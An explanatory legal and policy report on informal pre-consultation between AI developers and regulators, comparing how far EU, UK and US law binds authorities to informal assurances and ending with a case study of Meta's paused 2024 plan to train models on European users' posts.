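# Informal pre-consultation between AI developers and regulators, and what it commits each side to

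## How developers and regulators talk before a launch

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often talk to public authorities before releasing them. Some brief a regulator on their plans. Others submit a written risk assessment, lend a model to a government laboratory for testing, or sign a public promise about how they will behave. Pre-consultation is any contact between a developer and a public authority about a planned system before its launch, whether or not the law requires it.

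A company might tell a regulator in spring that it will launch an AI assistant in summer. Officials ask questions, the company answers them, nobody objects, and the assistant goes live. The company may think that the regulator accepted the plan by knowing about it and keeping quiet, while the regulator may think that it only listened and promised nothing. The difference becomes important only when somebody complains about the assistant in the autumn.

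An assurance is a statement by an authority about how it will treat a product, such as that it does not intend to open a case. An authority does not give an assurance merely by hearing about a plan or not objecting to it. Courts can sometimes hold an authority to a clear assurance, though the legal tests are strict. A reversal is action an authority takes against a product that was announced or launched after contact with that authority. The term does not imply that the authority had approved the product, and for most AI products there is no approval to give.

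### Approval before launch and enforcement after it

A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a medicines agency has studied the trial results and granted a licence, which settles most of what the company wants to know. A software company, by contrast, usually decides for itself that its product is lawful and launches it, and an authority steps in afterwards if it disagrees. Nearly all AI products are launched this way, even in the European Union (EU), which has the most detailed AI law.

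That law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its answers to common questions that the Act sorts AI systems into four groups by risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, such as some used in border control, must meet a list of safety requirements. Chatbots and the makers of deepfakes fall under transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. All other systems carry no obligations under the Act, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that they made up 85% of AI systems. That share may have changed, since the estimate predates the mass use of chatbots, but developers of ordinary products still have no one to ask for permission.

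High-risk systems come closest to needing approval. Before launch, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. For many of these systems, the provider carries out the check itself. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database.

Even this duty has not yet taken effect. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the original dates of 2026 and 2027 because the technical standards and national arrangements for assessing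 conformity were late. A company that launches a recruitment tool in December 2026 therefore faces no such check under the AI Act, though other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, already apply to it.

### Frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Governments worry about them more than about a recruitment tool because one model can serve millions of people for almost any purpose, including attacks on computer systems. Even so, neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence for them.

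The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of knowing that it will. Since a training run of this size has to be planned and paid for in advance, the Commission expects developers to estimate the computing power before a large run begins. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before the public does. The developer does not have to wait for an answer before launching, but it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

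The American threshold depends on what a model can do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the level of cyber capability above which a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark. A developer can count its own arithmetic operations but cannot run a classified test, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Developers can do this under a voluntary framework in the order, which also lets them give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it.

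Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This only prevents officials from building a licensing scheme on this framework. Section 5(a) preserves every power that federal departments already hold under other laws, so a developer can be free to launch without permission and still have to withdraw the product a week later.

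California passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The argument for this design is that the companies have much of the technical expertise and that the field changes too fast for fixed rules. If one accepts this argument, conversation between companies and governments becomes one of the main ways governments learn about the risks.

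### Personal data and the lead authority

AI developers in Europe were talking to data protection regulators well before the AI Act applied, because their models handle personal information. Models learn from text and images full of information about identifiable people, and users type in more every day. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs what organisations may do with that information.

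The GDPR does not require a general licence either; companies assess the risks themselves. Under Article 35, a company planning to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes the plan, the risks and the safeguards. Usually the company finishes the document, keeps it on file and goes ahead. If its safeguards cannot remove a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts. This formal procedure, called prior consultation, is one narrow kind of pre-consultation.

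Each EU country has a data protection regulator, called a supervisory authority. A company active across the Union deals mainly with the lead authority, the one in the country of its main establishment. For many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has more influence than the country's size would suggest. The other national authorities still have a say, and they sent comments when Meta told the DPC of its plans to train a model on Facebook and Instagram posts. The DPC ends its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) by saying that it keeps its "full range of regulatory functions".

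### Three kinds of public body

A developer that says it has "spoken to the government" may have spoken to any of several bodies with very different powers.

Some regulators can investigate and punish companies. The DPC can fine a company or order it to stop using personal data. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could only talk to developers in its first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* nonetheless calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice and says the office expects to hold more of them. The officials a developer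 talks to therefore belong to the office that may later fine it. What a developer offers in such talks can also become binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a developer proposes commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can give them legal force and close the matter.

Testing institutes have expertise but no power to punish developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines models before release but cannot block them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. These institutes can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but they cannot give it permission to launch.

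Ministries and agencies with national security powers form a separate group. Their tools include export controls, which were designed to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign parties and can also cover software. They may act quickly and on secret evidence. The groups overlap somewhat, since the NSA, an intelligence agency, now also measures AI models.

Contact with one of these bodies need not bind another, because each works under its own law and examines different questions. A data protection regulator satisfied with how a company collected its training data has formed no view on whether the model can help someone break into a bank's computers. It makes little difference if two bodies belong to the same government. Section 5(c) of the June order states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer that lends its model for testing gains no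 claim from the order against a department that later objects. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which the US government suspended three days after launch although, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers had spent weeks probing its safeguards.

### The channels

Six channels carry most of the traffic between developers and authorities.

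| Channel | Is the contact compulsory? | Does it end in a written result? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal briefing | No | Not as a rule |
| Prior consultation | Yes, if a DPIA shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce | Yes, if the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR |
| Regulatory sandbox | No | Yes, an exit report |
| No-action letter | No | Yes, if the agency grants one |
| Voluntary commitment | No | Yes, a text that the company signs or publishes |
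| Pre-release testing | No, in the US and the UK | Sometimes, and often not a public one |

In an informal briefing, the company explains its plan in a meeting, a call or an exchange of letters. This channel involves the least procedure and is probably the hardest to reconstruct afterwards. The European Commission encourages it, asking for "close informal cooperation" while developers are still training their largest models, when plans are easier to change than after launch.

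Only prior consultation is compulsory, and the duty is narrow. The Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* describes it as a request for written advice on the risks that remain after safeguards are applied. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, the authority must give that advice only if it thinks the plan would infringe the regulation, and it has up to eight weeks to do so. A company with an acceptable plan may therefore receive no written advice.

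A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops or tests a product under a plan agreed with a regulator. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a limited period of guidance on new and complex legal questions, with an exit report at the end. Other authorities must take that report "positively into account" when they check the product, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The report therefore gives the company more than a briefing would, but it is not a licence. Each EU country has until 2 August 2027 to open at least one sandbox.

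In a no-action letter, an agency or its staff say that, if stated conditions are met, they do not intend to take enforcement action over conduct the company has described. Of the six results in the table, this is the closest to an assurance in the full sense.

Companies make voluntary commitments to the public in writing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by early December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The deadline makes that commitment easier to check, whether or not it is legally binding.

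Pre-release testing can leave very little for outsiders to read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House settled its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September. Under the June order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

### What to ask of each channel

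Three questions beyond the table's two columns help show how much either side can rely on a contact. They are needed because a signed document may promise almost nothing, and a compulsory procedure can end without a response.

The developer may hand over a slide presentation, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), or access to the model itself. The more useful the material is to the authority, the more it can harm the developer, since an honest risk assessment also lists the product's weaknesses. A regulator may open an investigation based on that list, while a testing institute can do little except report it.

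An authority's questions and recommendations show a company where problems may arise while it can still change the product. The company learns what the authority will do after the change only if it gets an assurance, which covers only the facts the company described. This is awkward for AI products because they keep changing after launch, and a regulator briefed on the first version may know little about the fourth. For the purposes of the AI Act, however, the European Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large training run as the same model, even if the company sells them under new names.

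In the case of the summer assistant, neither side has given up any freedom to act unless it made a promise. The regulator can still open an investigation in the autumn. The company could have launched even if the regulator had objected, and it may change the assistant the week after the meeting unless it has promised not to or the law forbids the change. The meeting gave the company some warning of what worries the regulator, while the regulator got an early look at the product.

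## When a regulator's informal assurance is legally binding

Most companies that launch an AI product after talking to a regulator have no promise to rely on. Sometimes an official does offer reassurance in a meeting or an email, and the authority later disregards it. Whether a court will hold the authority to what the official said depends heavily on the jurisdiction.

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, courts in the EU, the UK and Ireland can hold an authority to a clear assurance. American courts start with estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement others relied on. Estoppel is common in disputes between private parties but almost never succeeds against the federal government. The leading cases are mostly about tax, benefits and subsidies, because people have long asked officials about money before acting.

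### EU law: precise assurances from an authorised source

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, protects expectations that an authority creates by giving people "precise assurances". Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid* describes a dispute over state aid (public subsidies to businesses) in which the Court restated its test. The information must be "precise, unconditional and consistent", but it can take any form, so an email can be enough. An earlier EU judgment, which Nordic Procurement Enforcement reproduces, also required the information to come from "authorised and reliable sources".

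An assurance such as "We see no major obstacles" is not precise, because nobody can tell which obstacles the officials looked for. "We will not object if the final version keeps these safeguards" is conditional, and the company would at least have to show that it had kept them. The applicants in the state aid dispute complained that the European Commission had given them inconsistent information over several dealings. Inconsistent information is a reason to refuse protection under the test, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected their claim.

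*Competition Law in Tourism* discusses another subsidy case, in which the recipients said they could expect approval because they had started work only after the Commission received notice of the aid. The court applied the same test, which depends on what the authority told the recipients rather than what it heard from them.

VATupdate's *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020) uses *Elmeka*, a Greek tax case, to explain that national authorities must also respect legitimate expectations when they apply EU law. The principle therefore covers the Irish Data Protection Commission when it enforces the GDPR. In *Elmeka* the Court of Justice also told the national court to consider whether the taxpayer could reasonably have believed that the decision came from a competent authority. Under that test, a company might be protected if it was mistaken about one official's powers, but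 it is unlikely to be protected if it relied on a testing institute's view of data protection law.

Even a precise assurance from the right official is not binding if it contradicts the law. In *Infinis Energy Holdings v HM Treasury* (2016), a dispute over a tax exemption for renewable energy, the English Court of Appeal applied the EU principles and required an assurance to be lawful as well as precise, according to 11KBW's *Legitimate expectation*. This seriously limits what an AI developer can rely on, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and an official cannot supply one by email.

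Someone who relied on wrong advice may still try to recover the loss. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 14 July 2022* (2022) concerned a claim for compensation under national law after an authority gave wrong information about who counted as a young farmer under an EU subsidy scheme. For an AI company, such compensation would cover some of the cost of a failed launch but would not give it permission to continue.

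### UK law: full disclosure and a clear answer

British courts demand similar clarity and look closely at how the company asked its question. The leading case is *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agencies* (1990). According to Digestible Notes' *Legitimate Expectations*, investors and underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had sought assurances from the tax authority about whether it would tax the inflation-linked gain on certain bonds as capital or as income. The tax authority later treated the gain as income, and the investors lost in court. Monckton Chambers (2011), a group of barristers, notes that courts have repeatedly started from the principles in this judgment in tax cases.

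Lord Justice Bingham held that a promise is binding only if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Later judgments repeat this phrase, including the one in *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*. He also said that taxpayers must give full details of the specific transaction, make it plain that they want a considered ruling, and explain how they intend to use it.

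Because of this duty of full disclosure, a regulator's assurance covers only what the company disclosed. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its assistant will read users' messages but leaves out that the messages will also train the next model. If officials see no problem, they have approved only the reading, and the company cannot use their answer to defend the training. The company must also say that it wants a ruling, because an official who thinks the conversation is casual has little reason to check her answer with a lawyer.

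A regulator can sometimes withdraw even a favourable written answer, as the House of Lords' decision in *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994) shows. Matrix had described an investment scheme to a local tax inspector, who confirmed that investors would receive tax allowances. The Revenue's head office then revoked the assurance, and the Lords let the revocation stand. The judges examined whether Matrix had disclosed enough, and whether it could rely on a local inspector when head office had earlier indicated that local assurances would not be binding. Lord Griffiths called the clearance "a bad mistake" and thought a careful reading of Matrix's letter would have revealed the problem, but the inspector's carelessness did not make the assurance binding.

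An official's inexperience does not necessarily weaken a company's claim to rely on their assurance. In *Timothy Rex Bamber, R (on the application of) v Commissioners of HMRC*, the judge would not call a tax officer unsuitable to make an expenses agreement merely because she had never made one of that kind before. She had relevant training, her colleague had selected her for the task, and the company could not have known if she was unsuitable.

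A company that passes the *MFK* test can still lose. English law traditionally gave only procedural protection, such as a hearing before the authority changed its mind, as Barak-Erez explains in *The Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*. But the Court of Appeal enforced a promise itself in *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients a home for life at Mardon House, then decided to close it, largely to save money. The court found that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power, and that no overriding public interest justified it. Sykes, in *Promises, promises*, quotes a broader rule, under which an authority must honour its promise "unless there is good reason not to do so".

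An AI developer would probably find it hard to win on the same basis as *Coughlan*, where the promise was made to a few patients and the authority broke it for mainly financial reasons. A data protection regulator that broke a promise would usually cite harm to users, who took no part in the discussions, and its statutory duties, which courts are reluctant to let a promise obstruct.

Very occasionally, a British court protects someone who received no clear promise. In *Regina v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Unilever plc*, the Revenue had accepted the company's late claims for more than twenty years and then refused them without warning. The Court of Appeal called the refusal an abuse of power, but no chatbot developer can show twenty years of consistent treatment by a regulator.

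### US law: estoppel against the government

The US Supreme Court dealt with oral advice in *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984). A non-profit provider of home health care asked whether it could claim staff salaries from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, when another federal grant already covered them. The manager at Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments, said it could. The provider expanded, and its annual budget rose from about $200,000 to about $900,000. The government later asked it to repay $71,480.

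The Court sided with the government. The provider had lost no legal right, because it had to return only money it should never have received. Its reliance was also unreasonable, because it knew that Travelers passed on information and could not settle questions of policy. The advice was oral, and the Court explained that putting advice in writing makes an official reflect on it and lets other people review it.

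Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy employee how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension. The employee gave him wrong advice and an out-of-date form. Richmond worked overtime, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. Although he had received written advice, the US Supreme Court held in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that an official's mistake cannot oblige the Treasury to pay money that Congress has not authorised.

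The ruling covers only claims for public money, and the Court left open whether estoppel could succeed in other cases. But it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. The US Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209 Estoppel* suggests that estoppel might still be possible in a case of "serious affirmative misconduct" by government employees. An official's honest misjudgment of an AI product would fall well short of that standard.

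A developer's best argument may come from Justice White's separate opinion in *Richmond*. White distinguished between stopping the government from using a discretionary power in one case and making it violate a statute. A company that wants an agency to keep to its decision not to sue is asking for only the first. Its claim is therefore less hopeless than Richmond's, though the company would still have to show reasonable reliance and real harm.

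### Fair notice and reliance interests

American companies are more likely to succeed when they challenge how an agency changed its position. The Constitution's Due Process Clause requires fair notice, so people must be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes them for doing it.

The US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) applied this rule to swearing and nudity on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had published guidance in 2001 under which a brief, isolated remark was less likely to count as indecent. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy, then applied it to programmes from 2002 and 2003. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million over seven seconds of nudity. The Court set the FCC's orders aside because the broadcasters had not received fair notice of the stricter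 policy.

The FCC had not fined Fox, another broadcaster in the case, and had said that it would not hold the programmes against Fox later. The government wanted to rely on this informal assurance, but the justices found it insufficient because the law still allowed the FCC to use its findings to increase a future penalty.

Fair notice mainly protects a company from punishment for what it has already done. The judgment left the FCC free to change its policy for the future. A developer could therefore avoid a fine for a product's first two months on the market and still have to withdraw it.

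Reliance interests are the plans and investments people have made because of an existing policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court reviewed the ending of a programme that had let some 700,000 people who came to the country as children postpone deportation. The department had not considered that these people had enrolled in degrees, bought homes and started careers in reliance on the programme. The Court called this omission arbitrary and sent the decision back to the department. It also said that the department could still end the programme after weighing those interests, so the ruling gave the people affected no right to stay.

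The government had argued that nobody could rely on the programme because its founding memo said it conferred no substantive rights. The Court answered that such disclaimers weaken reliance but do not automatically remove it. A developer could try the same argument against section 5(c) of the June 2026 executive order, under which the order creates no enforceable rights. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that law schools should now teach reliance as a standard question in reviewing agency decisions.

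The Court has since shown that vague guidance gives such a claim little support. In the US Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had described one standard of evidence in its guidance and applied a stricter one. The justices unanimously disagreed, because officials had discussed many kinds of study without making anything like "a hard-and-fast commitment" about which would be enough. The Court assumed, without deciding, that its rules on changes of position cover nonbinding guidance. The FDA had also called the companies' marketing plans critical and then not considered them, and the Court sent the question of whether this had made any difference back to the lower court.

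Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights the Court's statement that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". This is the judgment's most important point for AI developers, because most informal briefings leave a company with that kind of belief.

This review also largely excludes export control decisions, because the requirement to consider reliance comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted most of those decisions from the Act. The Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5, in what Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "a secret letter issued without warning". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June 2026, arguing among other things that the letter restricted informational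 materials. That argument challenges the government's power to act at all and does not depend on any promise.

### What binds the developer

A developer's statements about its plans bind it very little. A company that tells a regulator "We will launch in June with a filter for medical questions" is stating an intention, and it can usually drop the filter in May. It faces more legal risk if it signs something or misstates a fact.

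An undertaking is a formal promise to a regulator or a court. If a company breaks one, the authority can generally enforce the promise without proving the original violation. In the United States, a company that breaches a final order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can face a financial penalty for each violation. Breaching a commitment under the EU's AI Act has similarly serious consequences once the European Commission has made the commitment legally binding.

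A contract binds the developer only to its terms. A testing agreement might give government researchers two weeks with a model and require both sides to keep the results confidential. The developer can then launch the model without fixing the problems the researchers find, unless the agreement also requires fixes. If the developer withdraws access after one week, the government may have a claim for breach, depending on the remedies in the agreement.

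False statements carry heavier consequences. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. The statement need not be made under oath, so the law can apply to an informal briefing. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. In Britain, it is an offence to lie in response to an information notice from the data protection regulator.

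An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie. Silence is harder to judge. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact that the company had a duty to reveal, but a company does not always have a duty to volunteer bad news. It can therefore leave an awkward fact out of a voluntary briefing without breaking the law and still, under *MFK*, lose any benefit from the regulator's answer.

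Deception law applies when a company tells the public something different from what it told officials. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits misleading claims that are likely to affect consumers' decisions, and the EU and the UK have comparable consumer laws. If a company promises on its website that it never trains models on private messages, but its slides for the regulator describe such training, the slides are evidence that the promise is misleading. California's Senate Bill 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

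A developer's executive may go to prison for lying to a regulator in a meeting, while the government rarely faces any consequences when an official gives a wrong answer in good faith.

### "We have no further questions at this stage"

Suppose the company with the summer assistant sends a regulator ten slides in April. The slides describe how the assistant reads users' messages to suggest replies, but omit that the company will store the messages and train its next model on them. An official emails back, "We have no further questions at this stage." The company launches the assistant in June. In August, after complaints, the regulator orders the company to stop and proposes a fine.

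Under EU law the company fails at the first step. The official did not say how the authority would treat the assistant, so there is no precise assurance to enforce, and the words "at this stage" leave room for questions later. The official may also have lacked the power to commit the authority.

In the UK, the email fails the *MFK* test because it contains no clear promise. The company also weakened its case by not asking for a ruling and not mentioning the training, which is what users complained about.

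In the United States, the company has a written record in the email, which the provider in *Heckler* lacked. But the official made no false statement, and a sensible company would not take the end of the official's questions as permission. The agency also did not change its position, because it had not taken one. The company might still defeat the fine for lack of fair notice if the agency's published guidance had treated such training as acceptable, but the email would add little to that argument.

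Now suppose the company had described the training in April, asked for a decision and explained that it would launch in reliance on the answer. The head of the authority replies: "On the facts in your letter, we consider this training lawful and will take no action over it before next June." Under EU law, this assurance is precise and comes from an authorised source. The company therefore has a real case if the legality of the training is a matter of judgment, but it loses if the GDPR plainly forbids the training. A British court would find that the regulator made a clear promise after full disclosure, then ask whether it had a good enough reason to break that promise, which a leak of users' messages in July might provide.

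Estoppel would probably still fail in the United States. But the company could argue strongly that a fine for June to August punished it without fair notice. If the Administrative Procedure Act applied, the agency would also have to explain its change of position and take the company's reliance seriously. The agency could probably still order the training to stop.

Changing only one side of the exchange would help much less. Even if the developer had disclosed everything, the regulator's original email would still not be a promise. If the regulator had instead made a clear promise in reply to the original ten slides, it would cover reading messages but not the training.

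### Should informal assurances bind more often?

In *Richmond*, the US Supreme Court gave the main argument against binding the government to its officials' advice. An administration that disliked a law could tell people that it did not apply, and courts would then have to enforce the advice over the statute. Agencies have hundreds of thousands of employees, some of whom will give wrong advice. In data protection, making that advice binding would also take rights away from users who never heard about the developer's meeting with the regulator.

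AI products make the case stronger because the facts about them change quickly. A regulator might reasonably accept an assistant in April and object in August because the company has connected it to users' bank accounts or somebody has found a way around its safeguards. A promise tied closely to the April facts would not cover the assistant once it was connected to bank accounts, but it might well still apply after the safeguards were bypassed, if everyone had honestly believed in April that they worked.

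But companies will disclose less if candour brings them no benefit. A cautious lawyer may advise sending the regulator a shorter risk assessment. The Court itself acknowledged in *Heckler* that citizens have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the action against Fable 5, for which the government had published no criteria, and warns that arbitrary-looking regulation invites gaming and selective compliance.

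In *Richmond*, the justices replied to this worry by predicting that a binding rule would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would restrict what their staff could say. They expected people who could not afford lawyers to lose most, and the same might be true of small AI developers. Both predictions are plausible, but the judgments support them with reasoning rather than measurements.

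The British approach deals with part of the problem, because a company can hope for protection only if it discloses everything relevant. Congress can create similar incentives by statute, and the Court listed several laws, including the FTC Act, that protect some people who relied on official advice. Some regulatory sandboxes offer protection from fines, and no-action letters set out what an agency intends to do. Changing facts are also much less of a concern when a company asks only for protection from fines, because a regulator that cannot punish the company for June and July can still stop the assistant in August.

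## Informal briefings of data protection authorities

An informal briefing is the quickest way for a company to find out what a data protection authority thinks of a planned AI product. Unlike prior consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR, it has no set form or deadline, and the authority does not have to reply. Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls this work supervision. Its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) reports a significant increase in AI-related contacts between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI.

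### How a briefing runs

Either the developer or the regulator can start the conversation. In answer to a freedom of information request, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), explained that Meta had contacted it about training AI on British users' data, whereas the ICO had written to OpenAI and Google to ask what they were doing.

The company describes the product and its timetable, then sends documents, mainly the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which is a written risk analysis. It also sends drafts of the notices users will see, so officials can check whether an ordinary person would understand them. A company that does not plan to ask users for consent often relies on "legitimate interests", another legal basis in the GDPR. This basis applies only if the company has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and people's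 rights do not outweigh it. The company explains its reasoning on these three conditions in a separate document, which the authority may also want to read.

Officials then ask questions and make recommendations, and the company replies with explanations or a revised plan. This may take several rounds. The observations in the DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) suggest that the subjects include transparency, legal basis, the right to object, collecting no more data than necessary, children, and automated decisions.

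By June 2025 the DPC had made 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok, according to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). Because this was an award entry, the DPC had reason to present its work favourably. It reported that numerous companies had made improvements, but not how many of the 97 recommendations they adopted. It described its aim as ensuring "at high level" that a product meets the requirements before it goes live, so going through the process does not necessarily mean that officials have examined the product closely.

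Both sides keep letters and notes of meetings, but the public usually sees only a press statement. The ICO refused to release its correspondence with Meta or the minutes of their meetings. It argued that companies would speak less openly if they expected publication, and pointed out that its staff can commit a crime by disclosing confidential business information without lawful authority.

In the EU, the lead authority can pass a company's plans to its counterparts in other countries and collect their comments. It can also ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The other authorities have a formal right to object when the lead authority sends them a draft decision. A briefing produces no draft decision, so the others' influence depends mostly on what the lead authority shares and how hard they press that authority.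 In urgent cases, Article 66 of the GDPR lets them act alone and impose measures in their own country for up to three months.

### Meta's first attempt

In March 2024, Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on content that adults in Europe had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC later said it reviewed the first correspondence, identified "a number of issues" and told Meta about its concerns. It did not say when it raised them.

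Meta began notifying users on 22 May and sent more than two billion notifications and emails, each with a link to an objection form. The change would take effect on 26 June. People who did nothing would have their public posts included, because Meta relied on legitimate interests rather than consent.

On 4 June the Norwegian data protection authority wrote that it was "doubtful" whether the approach was legal. Two days later noyb, a Vienna privacy group chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to use the urgency procedure. Citing unspecified reports, noyb (2024) alleged that the plan rested on a "deal" with the DPC.

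The DPC had heard Meta's intentions directly from the company, but noyb had only Meta's published notices and privacy policy. The group read the policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, public or not, except chats between individuals. Meta maintained that it would use only public content. They may have disagreed partly because a privacy policy can permit more than a company currently intends to do.

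Meta answered on 10 June in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), writing that it was "in consultation" with the DPC and had "incorporated their feedback to date". The words "to date" suggest that the consultation was still going on, but a reader could easily take the statement to mean that the regulator was satisfied.

On 14 June, twelve days before the planned start, Meta announced a pause. It said the DPC had asked for the delay on behalf of the European authorities, and that it was "disappointed", particularly because those authorities had known of the plan since March. Meta also said it would not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being. *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner supported the Irish action.

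### What the DPC had said

The pause was a reversal, because an authority intervened against a plan it had known about for three months. It is harder to establish whether the DPC also changed its mind.

noyb (2024) claimed that it had. In the group's account, the DPC "initially approved" the plan and then made a "U-turn" when other regulators pushed back. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the DPC and other regulators had questioned Meta and had "all their concerns addressed". If the DPC did tell journalists something like this, it would help to explain why noyb thought that it had approved the plan.

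But having no further concerns on a given day is different from finding the training lawful, and neither noyb nor Meta produced a document in which the DPC made such a finding. Meta claimed only that it had informed the authorities and incorporated their feedback. If the DPC had promised not to act, Meta would have had an obvious reason to mention it on 14 June, when it was publicly complaining about the request.

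The DPC (2024) published three sentences that day. It welcomed Meta's decision to pause, said the decision followed "intensive engagement", and promised to continue that engagement together with the other authorities. It gave no reasons and mentioned no earlier view of its own. noyb, quoted in Enterprise Times (2024), complained that no outsider could tell what the engagement had involved or why the DPC had changed its position.

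On this evidence, Meta had no assurance, and an argument from legitimate expectation would have failed because there was no clear promise. The DPC's 2025 account also fits a simpler explanation, that the DPC had doubts from early on and Meta kept to its timetable while they talked. The published record is not enough to tell which version is right, because the letters from March to June 2024 remain confidential.

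### From the pause to the training

France's authority told noyb on 21 June that it would not open an urgency procedure because Meta had paused the launch, noyb records in its case log. Austria's authority refused in August, partly for the same reason and partly because individuals have no right to demand such a procedure, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. It then forwarded the complaint to the Dublin regulator, which noyb accused of making a deal. The Italian authority had forwarded its complaint there in July, as noyb notes, and so had the Spanish one, according to noyb's log of that case.

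Schrems also pointed out, in Reuters' *Meta pauses AI models launch in Europe due to Irish request*, that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, a change he thought would have made the commitment legally binding. Meta could in principle have ended the pause at any time, at the risk of an order from the DPC.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, which the board issued in December. The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, but said that authorities must examine each case. They should consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably expect a company to use their data this way. Safeguards such as removing names or giving people an easy way to object can help. The opinion gave all the national authorities the same criteria but did not decide whether Meta met them.

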